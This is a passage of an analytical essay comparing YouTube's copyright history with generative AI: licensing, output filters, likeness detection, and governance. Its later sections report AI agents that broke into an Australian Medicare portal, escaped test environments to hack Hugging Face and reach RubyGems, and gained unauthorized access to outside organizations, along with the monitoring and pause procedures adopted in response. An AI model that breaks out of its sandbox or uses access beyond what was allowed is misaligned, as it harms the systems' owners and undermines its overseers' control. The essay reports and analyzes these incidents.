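Users immediately made videos of SpongeBob, Pikachu and other characters. In one popular clip, a fake version of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, stood among Pokémon and said he hoped Nintendo would not sue. On October 3 Altman wrote that OpenAI would give owners more detailed control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness". He also said the company would try sharing revenue with owners who wanted users to generate their characters. Three days later the head of the Motion Picture Association, the Hollywood studios' trade group, replied that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not the studios'. Later that month a Japanese group representing anime and game companies objected that Japanese law generally requires permission in advance.

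YouTube's period of broadest tolerance lasted more than a year, while Sora's lasted three days. OpenAI had much weaker legal cover because its own model generated every frame. It might have argued that users chose the characters and that its feed merely hosted their videos, but a policy of allowing characters until an owner complained would have looked bad in a case about intent. OpenAI was also a large target. In early October its employees sold shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, while YouTube at the same stage had almost no money to lose. The studios had dealt with user uploads for two decades and quickly understood what was happening.

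Disney had reportedly opted out before the launch. On December 11, 2025, it agreed to license more than 200 characters from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and Star Wars to OpenAI for three years, and planned to invest $1 billion in the company. In *OpenAI and Disney just ended the 'war' between AI and Hollywood* (Roytburg, 2025), Sag said that such deals license outputs that would otherwise infringe, not the right to train. He thought OpenAI's case for training without permission was already strong. The danger, he said, was the "Snoopy problem": a model trained on many pictures of a character will tend to draw it, and copyright protects the character itself as well as each picture.

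The payment resembled YouTube's deals with the record labels, which took small stakes in YouTube before its sale to Google. Disney's compensation was entirely in warrants, which are rights to acquire OpenAI stock, with no cash license fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney's return would have depended on OpenAI's growth rather than on how often users generated characters such as Elsa or Darth Vader.

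On March 24, 2026, OpenAI said it would close Sora and that it and Disney were winding down their partnership. The three-year license had lasted about three and a half months. OpenAI was trying to simplify its products and did not blame copyright in its announcement. YouTube's licenses survived because the site already had the audience that the labels wanted to reach, whereas Disney had tied its license to a new product that did not last. The episode is good evidence that a few large owners can now force an AI company to change a policy within days, but we can learn little from it about whether sharing revenue from generated characters would work.

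### Record labels and AI music

The music disputes have followed YouTube's order of events most closely, and they involve the same three major labels. In June 2024 the labels sued Suno and its rival Udio, whose software generates complete songs from a short description. Suno acknowledged in court that it had trained on tens of millions of recordings, including essentially all the music of reasonable quality it could reach on the open internet, and argued that this was fair use.

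Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both Udio and Suno the next month. The labels did not disclose what they received. Udio agreed to launch a licensed service in 2026 and almost immediately stopped letting users download their songs. After subscribers protested, it briefly reopened downloads. Suno promised Warner that it would replace its models with licensed ones and restrict downloads. Warner's artists could choose whether to let their voices and names be used. Universal and Sony did not join Warner's settlement with Suno.

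These licenses changed the product more than YouTube's did. In 2007 a wedding guest could still upload her video, and the label began to earn money from it, whereas Udio users could no longer download the songs they had made. The labels had reason to insist on this restriction, because generated songs compete with their catalogs on Spotify, while a wedding video that plays a Warner song mostly advertises it.

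The settlements also covered only some of the rights. GEMA, which controls compositions, still won against Suno in Munich eight months after Warner's deal with the company. YouTube also had to deal with separate rights in recordings and compositions, but it could identify which song was in a video and who owned each right. If its fair use defence fails, an AI music company that has already trained on tens of millions of songs needs permission for all of them at once.

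Sharing revenue is harder too. Content ID determines payment by finding Franklin's recording in a video. If a user asks Suno for a soul song, the result may draw on Franklin and thousands of other singers, and there is no single recording to find. Sag's brief cites a 2026 paper by Zheng Dai and David Gifford, *Outputs of Generative Diffusion Models Are Often Unattributable*. Labels can still divide money by the size or popularity of each catalog, or by how often users ask for an artist by name, but these formulas favor famous artists and may not reflect what the model learned.

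Unlike companies that grew before licensing, the music startup Klay announced licences with all three major labels in November 2025, before releasing its service to the public. This weakens the argument that nobody can build an AI music product with permission, but it doesn't show that a startup with less funding could afford the licences or that listeners will want the product.

### Who can afford a license

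Sag estimates that licensing enough text to train a large language model would take a billion deals. At $10 of staff time per deal, a developer would spend $10 billion before paying any author. Licensing is easier for pictures, films and music, where a few companies own much of the most popular material. Developers therefore buy from owners with large catalogues or strong legal claims. OpenAI's 2024 deal with News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. A deal with a local newspaper or a blogger would rarely be worth the legal fees.

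The cost of a dispute also favors large developers. Anthropic could pay $1.5 billion because it had raised $13 billion that same month. ROSS, a small company founded by three students, shut down in early 2021, blaming the cost of the litigation. The appeals court ruled against it more than five years later. Unlike ROSS, Veoh won its case. Universities and groups that release open models have another problem. Because anyone can run such a model on their own computer, its developers can't count its outputs to calculate a royalty or stop it from generating a character when the owner objects.

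Some incumbents need fewer licences. Google has said that it trains some of its models on YouTube videos, and YouTube's terms of service give it broad rights over what users upload. Since late 2024, creators have been able to let other companies train on their videos, with permission off by default, but YouTube offers no similar setting for Google's own training. Google once needed record labels to forgive infringing uploads to YouTube. It now holds one of the largest video collections in the world, and rivals can't license an equivalent.

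People who worry about market concentration disagree about the remedy. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, filed a brief supporting the publishers suing OpenAI. Engine, which lobbies for startups, filed one supporting OpenAI, according to Hendrix. If judges decide that training on lawfully obtained works is fair use, small developers can train without licenses, but authors lose their main source of bargaining power. If judges require licenses, authors with works to license will gain, and the developers that can pay will face fewer competitors.

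Collective licensing could ease this conflict. A society like GEMA could sell one license covering many owners' works and pay each owner a share, which would spare a startup thousands of negotiations. The talent agency Creative Artists Agency and the Human Consent Foundation argued in their brief that AI training licenses are workable. But a society still has to represent nearly everyone whose work a developer uses, and the payment per work could be tiny. If AI companies paid $1 billion a year and a society divided it evenly among a billion web pages, books, songs and pictures, each would earn a dollar.

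## Can content matching work on AI output?

A license that pays owners for each use requires a way to tell which works an AI system has used. Content ID can do this for uploads because it has a reference file of the work, a copy similar enough for software to match to that file, and an owner entitled to decide what happens to the copy. With AI output, at least one of these is often missing.

AI companies mainly rely on filters and on training their models to refuse, according to *Obliviate* (2025), a paper on removing memorized text from models. An output filter blocks or alters what a model produces before the user sees it. If the user later posts the result on YouTube or a music service, that platform can run its own check.

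### From a copied page to a borrowed style

| Output | Reference | Close enough to compare? | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memorized page of a novel | The book's text | Yes, almost word for word | The copyright owner, unless the use is fair |
| Wonder Woman in a new scene | Thousands of drawings and film frames, no single file | Only if software can recognize the character | Usually the copyright owner |
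| A cloned voice singing a new song | The singer's recordings | Yes, as a voice | The singer in some places, under laws other than copyright |
| A new song in a singer's style | None | No | Nobody |

A memorized page is the easiest case because it closely resembles a pirated clip. In 2025 tests reported in *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), two of four commercial models reproduced most of the first Harry Potter novel when simply asked. Most of the experiments with other books recovered far less.

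Content matching is harder for a character like Wonder Woman. Copyright protects the character herself, so a new picture of her waiting for a bus can infringe even if it matches no comic panel or film frame. DC Comics' artists have drawn her in many costumes and styles since 1941, and no single file contains what those drawings have in common. Software has to learn from many examples what makes her recognizable, which makes it more like a classifier than like Shazam. Recognizing a character also doesn't establish who owns a particular version. The Mickey Mouse of 1928 entered the US public domain in 2024, but Disney still owns the features it added later.

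A singer's recordings can serve as references for a cloned voice, but copyright covers the recordings, not the voice. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), the Ninth Circuit held that a company can be liable under California law for deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product. Rules differ between states, and Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025) reported that likeness had no federal framework like copyright's. YouTube had endorsed the NO FAKES Act, a bill that would require platforms to act quickly on requests to remove AI-generated likenesses.

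A new soul song in Aretha Franklin's style has no reference file because nobody owns a style. Copyright protects particular words, notes and images, but not ideas or techniques. If it protected styles, the first person to sing in a new way could charge everyone who followed. US law also lets anyone imitate the sound of a recording if they don't copy the recording itself.

A song can be hard to separate from its style. A jury decided in 2015 that "Blurred Lines" infringed Marvin Gaye's song. When an appeals court upheld most of that verdict, a dissenting judge objected that the decision let Gaye's family copyright a musical style. A filter that blocked every song resembling Franklin's would give her label a right it doesn't have under the law.

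### Checking for copied text

Copilot, a coding assistant from the software host GitHub, already checks its suggestions for copying. According to GitHub, it compares each suggestion and the surrounding code against an index of all the public code on GitHub's site. The comparison covers about 150 characters. The user or their employer chooses whether Copilot discards a match or shows the user where the code came from and under what license, whereas under Content ID the rights holder decides what happens to a match. Usually, fewer than 1 percent of suggestions match. The index leaves out private code and code stored elsewhere, and GitHub refreshes it only every few months.

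*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter for ordinary prose called BloomScrub. It stores every run of 25 characters from the protected texts in a Bloom filter, a compact index that sometimes reports a false match but never misses a real one. The software then looks up each run of 25 characters in the model's answer and joins neighboring matches into longer quotations. If a quotation exceeds a set length, a language model rewrites it and the software checks again. If the answer still contains a quotation that is too long after a fixed number of attempts, the system can refuse to answer.

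The researchers gave a model the openings of news articles and measured the longest passage it copied from what followed.

| Method | Longest copied passage, first set of articles | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 characters | 314 |
| Telling the model not to copy | 542 | 575 |
| Steering the model away from the source text | 291 | 218 |
| Blocking word sequences found in the source | 73 | 164 |
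| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |

Instructions alone did not limit the worst copying. BloomScrub nearly eliminated long quotations, and the model still answered factual questions about the articles almost exactly as well as before.

The filter guarantees only that output doesn't literally copy texts in its index. A chapter that follows a novel scene by scene in different words may infringe without sharing 50 consecutive characters with the original. Rewriting a text until the filter finds no match doesn't necessarily change whether it infringes, just as re-editing a video to get past Content ID doesn't. *We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (2026) argues that developers should use the results of such tests to reduce copying, but that the results should not count as findings of infringement.

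### Characters, logos and famous faces

Companies that offer image models can filter the request, the picture, or both. To test how often they do, Hoag, Modas and colleagues at Sony's AI research group sent 1,809 prompts to each of 14 image models in March 2026 (*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, 2026). The prompts covered 201 fictional characters, celebrities and company logos. A third named the subject, and the rest only described its appearance.

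Stability AI's hosted models refused about 1 percent of the prompts, while one of Amazon's refused about half. The three strictest models refused around 80 percent of the prompts that named a subject, and most of the ones they accepted asked for logos. When the prompts left out the name, the average refusal rate across all 14 models fell to 7 or 8 percent, and more than a quarter of these prompts still produced a recognizable subject. This suggests the filters depend heavily on names. Of 56 sample requests for Wonder Woman, the models refused 15 and drew her for 40.

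The researchers also needed software to judge the pictures. They tested 14 models that interpret images on 14,809 pictures that people had labeled. The best model was right on 67.7 percent of them, while answering "no" every time would have scored 53.5 percent. The chosen model tended to see protected subjects where there were none, so the rates of recognizable output are rough. *Copyright Infringement Risk Reduction via Chain-of-Thought and Task Instruction Prompting* (2025) used human judges instead, noting that models of this kind raise false alarms and simple measures of similarity miss obvious copies.

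Software does much better when it only has to recognize items on a short list. *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos* (2026) compared AI-generated videos with references for 50 copyrighted characters and concepts. Its method flagged 138 of 139 infringing videos and none of the 112 others. A filter that wrongly flags 2.6 percent of non-infringing videos would still have a one-in-20 chance of flagging none of 112, so the test does not show that the false-alarm rate is close to zero.

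A larger registry makes false alarms more likely because each added reference is another chance for an accidental match. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) shows that if a registry holds *N* works and each comparison has probability *p* of a false match, an unrelated upload will produce *N* × *p* false matches on average. With ten million works and a one-in-a-million error rate, each unrelated upload would produce an average of ten false matches. To keep the chance of any false match below 1 percent, the error rate would have to be about one in a billion per comparison.

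The same paper tested a stricter check on images, which required matching details to line up geometrically. It removed about four in ten false matches with almost no loss of true copies. Removing the remaining false matches reduced the share of true copies found from about 60 percent to 21 percent.

### How a 95 percent filter can be wrong half the time

Suppose an AI company's users generate 100 million outputs a day and 1 percent of them infringe. A filter catches 95 percent of the infringing outputs and wrongly blocks 1 percent of the others.

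| | Total | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infringing outputs | 1,000,000 | 950,000 | 50,000 |
| Lawful outputs | 99,000,000 | 990,000 | 98,010,000 |

The filter makes 1.94 million blocks a day, and 51 percent of them are mistakes. It wrongly blocks only one lawful output in 100, but there are 99 lawful outputs for every infringing one. If only 0.1 percent of outputs infringed, 91 percent of blocks would be mistakes. At the original infringement rate of 1 percent, nine out of ten blocks would be correct only if the filter wrongly blocked no more than about one lawful output in 940.

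Fixing this with human review would be expensive. At one minute per block, checking a day's blocks would take about 4,000 people working eight-hour shifts. Content ID limits the harm from its mistakes because rights holders usually leave a claimed video up and take the advertising money. When an output filter blocks a request, the user usually gets nothing. Most people will reword the request and try again with little effort, but an illustrator working on a lawful parody may find that every wording is blocked.

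### Matching a face or a voice

YouTube's likeness detection applies the idea behind Content ID to people. Adults who enroll supply a government ID and a short video of their face, which serves as the reference. According to YouTube, the software searches each new upload once for that face. It can also flag real footage, including clips from the person's own channel. The person reviews the matches and can leave a video up or request its removal as a privacy violation.

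YouTube decides these removal requests itself and considers whether a video is parody or satire, whereas the claimant decides a Content ID dispute. When YouTube opened a likeness detection pilot to officials, journalists and political candidates, its *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* stressed that "detection does not guarantee removal". eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* pointed to the small number of removals and argued that acting on matches was the harder part.

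Android Authority reported that YouTube opened the tool to all adult users in 2026. By contrast, YouTube gives only a few thousand rights holders access to Content ID. An ID check is strong evidence that a face belongs to the person claiming it, while ownership of a song can depend on decades of contracts.

In September 2026 YouTube added voice as an extra check to make its face matches more accurate (Macdonald, 2026, *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections*). On December 4, Diab announced a tool that searches YouTube for AI-generated imitations of a participating artist's singing. The artist can request removal or leave the video up. The software has to determine both whose voice a recording resembles and whether AI generated it, because a human tribute singer may sound just as similar.

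Flynn (2026) reported in *YouTube cracks down on AI-generated music* that artists cannot yet earn money from these matches. Diab told Flynn that control had to come first and might "lead to future opportunities". Until they can earn money, artists have little financial reason to leave imitations up. Something similar may already be happening with Shorts, YouTube's brief vertical videos. Landa (2026) argues in *The current reality of rights management and Content ID on YouTube* that owners are turning from monetization to takedowns because claimed Shorts earn them nothing. The incentive is clear, although Landa's company manages rights for creators and benefits from their worry about strikes.

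### Detecting AI-made music

The French streaming service Deezer uses software that has a simpler task than Content ID. It looks for traces that music generators leave in the sound, so it can label a track as AI-made without knowing whose work the track resembles. Deezer trained the system on 94 million songs, according to *Deezer licenses AI music detection tool to French royalty agency Sacem* (Singh and Marchandon, 2026).

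Wendel (2026) reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. Deezer labels these tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, and had done so for more than 42 million by August 2026. They account for only 1 to 3 percent of listening. Deezer found that up to 85 percent of their streams in 2025 were faked to collect royalties, and it refuses to pay for those streams.

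Because AI tracks are so common, false positives make up a smaller share of the tracks a detector flags. Deezer's *Detect AI music* gives a false positive rate below 0.01 percent. If 90,000 human-made tracks arrived in a day, the software would mislabel fewer than nine. The French music research institute Ircam offers a detector with a false positive rate below 1 percent, which could mislabel as many as 900.

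This kind of detection supports labels, fraud checks and separate payment rules, but it cannot identify infringement, because a generated song can be original and a person can copy a melody without AI. The Swedish royalty society Stim told Reuters that detection tools alone could not settle copyright questions, and called for mandatory licensing and full disclosure of training data. Deezer's software also depends on examples from each generator, though the company says it has made progress on recognizing generators it has not trained on.

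### Tracing a song back to its training data

Sony has proposed a more ambitious tool that estimates how much each existing song contributed to a generated one. Its output might be "30 percent Beatles and 10 percent Queen", according to an example in heise online's *Sony technology identifies original songs in AI-generated music*, which cites Nikkei Asia. Labels could use these estimates to divide license income. Complete Music Update's *Sony boffins say new tech can reveal what music went into the* (2026) called the research exciting but a long way from a product.

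Sony AI has studied a form of training data attribution, which uses the model itself to estimate how much training songs influenced an output. Researchers make the model unlearn a generated song and then check which training songs it has become worse at predicting, on the theory that those songs shaped the output.

*ARIA* (2026) found that methods for estimating influence can rank training songs in nearly the same order whatever the output. If the same Franklin recording topped the list for a soul ballad, a techno track and a children's song, her label would collect money for all three because of a quirk in the scoring, with little evidence that she influenced them. *ARIA* also offers tests for spotting unreliable methods. These tests ranked four methods in the correct order on a model that writes musical notes, where the researchers knew the true influences.

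Comparing the output with the training recordings avoids this problem. It can find a reproduced fragment in music from any generator, but *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* (2026) points out that resemblance alone can't show how a particular work influenced the result. Another approach is to log the inputs. If a producer gives a generator three licensed recordings to build on, the software can log them and pay their owners each time they're used. The log is reliable for those three recordings but leaves out the millions of songs that trained the model.

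*A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) recommends combining a record of training inputs with a search of the output for training songs missing from that record. It cautions that the two together still cannot establish what creators are owed. A contract would still have to set how much a song used in training is worth when no trace of it can be heard in the output.

### Opting out before training

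Matching is technically easier before training than after it, because the developer has the files. Software could compare them with a registry of works whose owners have refused to allow training on them. In 2022, Stability AI agreed to train its next image model without the pictures that artists had listed with Spawning, a startup that ran such a registry.

The most common opt-out is a file called robots.txt, in which a website's owner tells crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which pages to leave alone. Franklin's label can use it to protect its own site but not a fan page with the same recording, and it works only if the crawler obeys it. A notice attached to the work itself would stay with copies unless somebody removed it. The law firm Bristows sees new standards for such notices developing but no frontrunner.

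The EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO, 2025) planned a Copyright Knowledge Centre to tell owners how developers may use their works. In July 2026, companies that had signed the EU's code of practice were still talking with EU officials about transparency on web crawling and opt-outs, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

### What the EU code asks of developers

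Developers of general-purpose AI models can voluntarily sign the code to show that they meet duties under the EU's AI Act. Its copyright chapter, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, commits signatories to collect only material they can lawfully access, and to obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable opt-outs.

Signatories to the code promise "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They must also forbid infringing uses in their terms. These commitments apply even when another company builds the product. The code doesn't set an error rate or require a particular kind of filter. Smaller developers can do less. Following the code does not amount to complying with copyright law.

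An earlier draft included a measure for developers to make best efforts to prevent overfitting, which means training a model so closely on particular examples that it memorizes them. In January 2025 an article in Tech Policy Press warned that this risked repeating the logic of upload filters under Article 17. COMMUNIA (2025) noted that the final version dropped the measure on memorization and relied on safeguards against infringing output. Developers may therefore leave a memorized song in a model if they can prevent the model from outputting it, though the Munich court treated memorized lyrics as copies in themselves.

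Rights holders get a contact point and can complain if a signatory breaks its commitments, but users have no similar right to challenge a blocked answer. Article 17, by contrast, guarantees uploaders a complaint procedure with human review.

### Old faults and new ones

Poor rights data would be a bigger problem for output filters than it is for Content ID, because a filter needs to know who owns a character, in which countries, and which AI companies have permission to use it. Under Disney's short-lived license, for example, a picture of Elsa would have been lawful in Sora but possibly unlawful in a rival's app.

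Owners with little bargaining power would probably still get less protection. Hoag and colleagues found that models refused well-known subjects only about 1.2 times as often as less famous ones, but they built their list by asking a language model to name characters, celebrities and brands, so it was unlikely to include an independent illustrator's creation. If companies accepted entries from anyone, people would register characters and tunes they don't own, as claimants did with Haydn's music on YouTube. False entries would also be harder to discover than on YouTube, because a chatbot user may see only a refusal, while an uploader can see who claimed her video.

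Privacy makes enforcement harder for copyright owners too. Viacom could search YouTube for its programs, but outsiders cannot search the answers an AI company's model gives users. Owners have to test the model with their own prompts, which shows what it can produce but not how often it does so for users.

The most serious new problem is that many people run models on their own computers. The three models that Hoag and colleagues ran this way did not refuse any of the prompts. A developer can train a model to avoid certain outputs before releasing it, but users can alter the model afterward, and the developer cannot add a filter to copies it no longer controls. The EU code requires developers of open models to warn users in the documentation that infringing uses are prohibited.

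The last place to check is the platform where the user posts the result, and a filter there has the same trouble with characters. If someone makes a Wonder Woman film at home and uploads it to YouTube, Content ID may find no match, because the film contains no footage or music from the studio's reference files. The studio would have to find the video on its own and send a notice.

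## Does the comparison hold for AI governance?

A studio that finds a homemade Wonder Woman film on YouTube knows what it owns, where the video is and whom to notify. Victims of many of the harms that worry AI regulators know much less. A pensioner who sends her savings to a caller imitating her grandson's voice may never learn whose software produced the imitation. People who might be killed in an attack carried out with a chatbot's help cannot send a notice beforehand.

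### The argument and its premises

People who expect AI to follow YouTube's course rely on an argument by analogy with four premises:

- Video platforms grew on conduct of doubtful legality.
- The law answered late, and mostly in money.
- The bargain that followed gave injured parties a workable remedy.
- AI developers are now in the same position.

Some people conclude that governments will treat AI as they treated YouTube, and others that they should. The forecast depends on incentives, such as whether companies still gain by moving first, and it could be right even if YouTube's bargain was a bad one. The recommendation also requires that the bargain was good and that its benefits would carry over to AI. For example, a composer who can't get access to Content ID might predict that AI companies will pay only the largest copyright owners, and still want a law to prevent it.

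The premise about growth is the best supported. YouTube cofounder Steve Chen estimated that the site would lose about four-fifths of its views without the obviously infringing videos. But the uploads were harder to defend legally than the company, which had a safe harbor.

Because of that safe harbor, the premise that the law came late is only half true. Congress wrote the rule seven years before YouTube opened, and it happened to suit the site's growth, but the courts were slow to interpret it. No court ordered YouTube to pay Viacom, and the large payments came through licenses. Grooveshark, however, had to close, and Megaupload's managers faced criminal charges.

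Lawmakers who act late can also require permission in advance instead of payment. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing its safety. It contained a poisonous solvent and killed more than 100 people. No law required safety tests, so officials could prosecute the maker only for calling the product an elixir when it contained no alcohol. The company paid a fine of $26,100. The next year Congress required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

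The remedy has worked better for some injured parties than for others. Content ID serves film studios and major labels well, but it claims only about half of independent labels' recordings, and it can take a critic's income from a review that may be lawful.

### What made bargaining possible

Warner could make a deal with YouTube in 2006 because several conditions held. Warner was an identifiable victim, since it was clear which recordings it owned. The harm was divisible, so Warner could settle its own claims without waiting for Universal. Money could repair the harm, because an unlicensed song mainly costs a label sales and fees. The owners were organized: a few companies controlled most popular music and employed people with authority to sign. Finally, fingerprinting software could recognize the songs in dispute.

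In a 1972 article, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished property rules from liability rules. Under a property rule, nobody may take a thing unless its owner agrees to a price. Under a liability rule, anyone may take it and pay a price that a court sets afterward. Copyright is mostly a property rule on paper, but a company that grows first and negotiates later treats it as a liability rule for as long as the lawsuits last. That is tolerable when the later payment leaves the owner roughly as well off as before.

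The table applies the five conditions to four kinds of harm.

| Condition | Copied novel | Cloned voice | AI agent that breaks into a government system | Catastrophic misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable victims | The author and publisher | The speaker, but not always the people the clone deceives | The agency, once it knows | Unknown until it happens |
| Divisible harm | Yes, book by book | For a singer's lost fees, but not for a disrupted election | Partly | No |
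| Harm that money repairs | Mostly | Lost fees, but not lost trust | The cost of repairs | No |
| Organized counterparts | Publishers and authors' groups | Unions and labels, but not private citizens | A government | None for future victims |
| Technique that recognizes the object | Text matching | Voice matching, with errors | Access logs, if someone reads them | None that is reliable |

The copied novel meets all five conditions fairly well, which is why Anthropic could settle with book owners for a fixed sum. But money doesn't fully repair the harm to a novelist who objects to training on principle.

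Voice cloning raises two problems, the imitation of performers and impersonation meant to deceive. A famous singer imitated by a music generator has a label and a lawyer to represent her, and her performances have a market price. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA won rules on consent and pay for digital replicas in its 2023 contract with the studios. People can also use the same software to impersonate someone and deceive others. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it. The Federal Communications Commission later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million. The call harmed Biden and also anyone who stayed home because of it, and no payment could give those people back their vote in that primary.

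### The Medicare portal

The break-in at an Australian government website shows what happens when the victim doesn't know about the harm. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. Early on June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, was researching medical spending. It was an internal version that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from a health research institute, it broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare.

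The agent retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the agency that the model had read parts of the portal's program files and settings and had created a small test file on the server. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or passwords.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after searching back through billions of training and evaluation runs. The company emailed Services Australia on September 10, which was 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for about a day and a half. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

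Notice and takedown would not have worked here because it relies on the victim to find the harm. Viacom could pay a contractor to search YouTube for its programs, but Services Australia could not search OpenAI's training runs. It apparently hadn't noticed the intrusion in its own systems either, so it depended on the company responsible to tell it.

A payment could settle part of the harm, the cost of investigating and repairing the portal, but Australia did not ask for a license fee. Governments do hire people to break into their systems, at a time and on terms the governments choose, but nobody proposes letting an AI company break in first and pay later.

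The dispute became political instead. Kobie's *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (2026) reported that Anthony Albanese had complained about the delay. OpenAI apologized for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, then appeared before Australian lawmakers, and the company conceded it had botched the handling, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

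### When the harm exceeds the company

A catastrophe meets none of these conditions. The company must also be able to pay for the harm it causes, and after a catastrophe it might not be. This condition is easy to overlook in YouTube's history because Google, which had about $11 billion in cash, bought YouTube before the largest lawsuit.

Suppose an attacker uses a model's instructions to release a pathogen that kills 500,000 people. At $10 million a life, somewhat less than US agencies assume when they weigh the cost of safety rules, the harm is $5 trillion. Investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025. If a company of that size were responsible, its entire value would cover only a tenth of the damages.

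This limit weakens the company's incentive to be careful. If the chance of such an attack is one in 1,000 a year, the expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the owners can expect to lose at most $500 million a year. If a safeguard that removes the danger costs $2 billion a year, society should want it, but the owners would save money by going without it. The owners' expected loss is even smaller if victims may fail to prove that the model contributed to the attack, or if a court decides that only the attacker is to blame.

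### Where governments have moved sooner

European regulators have acted much sooner on generative AI than they did on video platforms. YouTube had been open for 16 years when EU countries had to apply Article 17. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. No agency in the United States had comparable authority over YouTube. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, which could exceed the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay book owners only if turnover were above $50 billion. For most developers, losing access to the European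 market would be a greater threat than a fine.

The Act also changes the incentive to remain ignorant. YouTube's staff kept their protection by knowing little about individual clips. Developers of the most powerful models must look for the risks their systems pose and reduce them, so avoiding testing may itself break the rules.

The Commission has started to use these powers. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the first requests for information went to providers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site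 that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies had voluntarily supplied documents, but the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the investigations could open that month or in January, as summarized in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

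An investigation may still end in a negotiated deal. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that a developer can offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and that the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. European competition cases often end this way. This would differ from YouTube's deals because the company would negotiate with a public authority over its future conduct, and the people at risk would not need to identify themselves first.

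OpenAI has also restrained itself in ways that YouTube never did. In August 2026 it announced a two-week training pause following the Hugging Face breach. Under the new procedures described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring software alerts staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must pause the run if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

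OpenAI again stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, described separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI also announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside groups, including the evaluator METR, would examine its models and monitoring from inside the company. YouTube, by comparison, kept accepting uploads while it worked out what to do about copyright.

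These measures are weaker evidence than the Commission's powers, because OpenAI can change most of them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls rigorous safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, an "aspirational north star". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* distinguishes practices tied to legal requirements from the company's own approach to severe risks, which can go further. Content ID also went beyond what the law required, so YouTube set the rules itself.

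YouTube refused to sign the 2007 filtering principles, whereas OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to enact safety and security requirements now and strengthen them with experience. A large company can want such rules out of concern for safety and also benefit if smaller rivals struggle to comply, as critics of filtering duties feared.

### Where the old pattern persists

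The companies' disclosures have often been late. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission has acknowledged OpenAI's failure to file a report the AI Act required about an incident in May 2026. In that incident, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a repository of software packages.

The two parts of the delay in Australia deserve different judgments. For the first 54 days OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done, but for the next 29 its security team did. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives companies five days to make an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office. That deadline did not cover an Australian agency, but it shows what regulators consider feasible. Chen once expected to keep a CNN clip on YouTube until a legal demand arrived two weeks later.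 There is no evidence that OpenAI was similarly counting on a delay, but in both cases the company controlled the timing.

Developers also have an unsettled legal exemption, as YouTube did. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before a company puts it on the market or into service. According to the preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lawmakers wanted to respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research. The agents that broke into other organizations' systems did so during tests, so the companies can argue that the Act doesn't cover those incidents.

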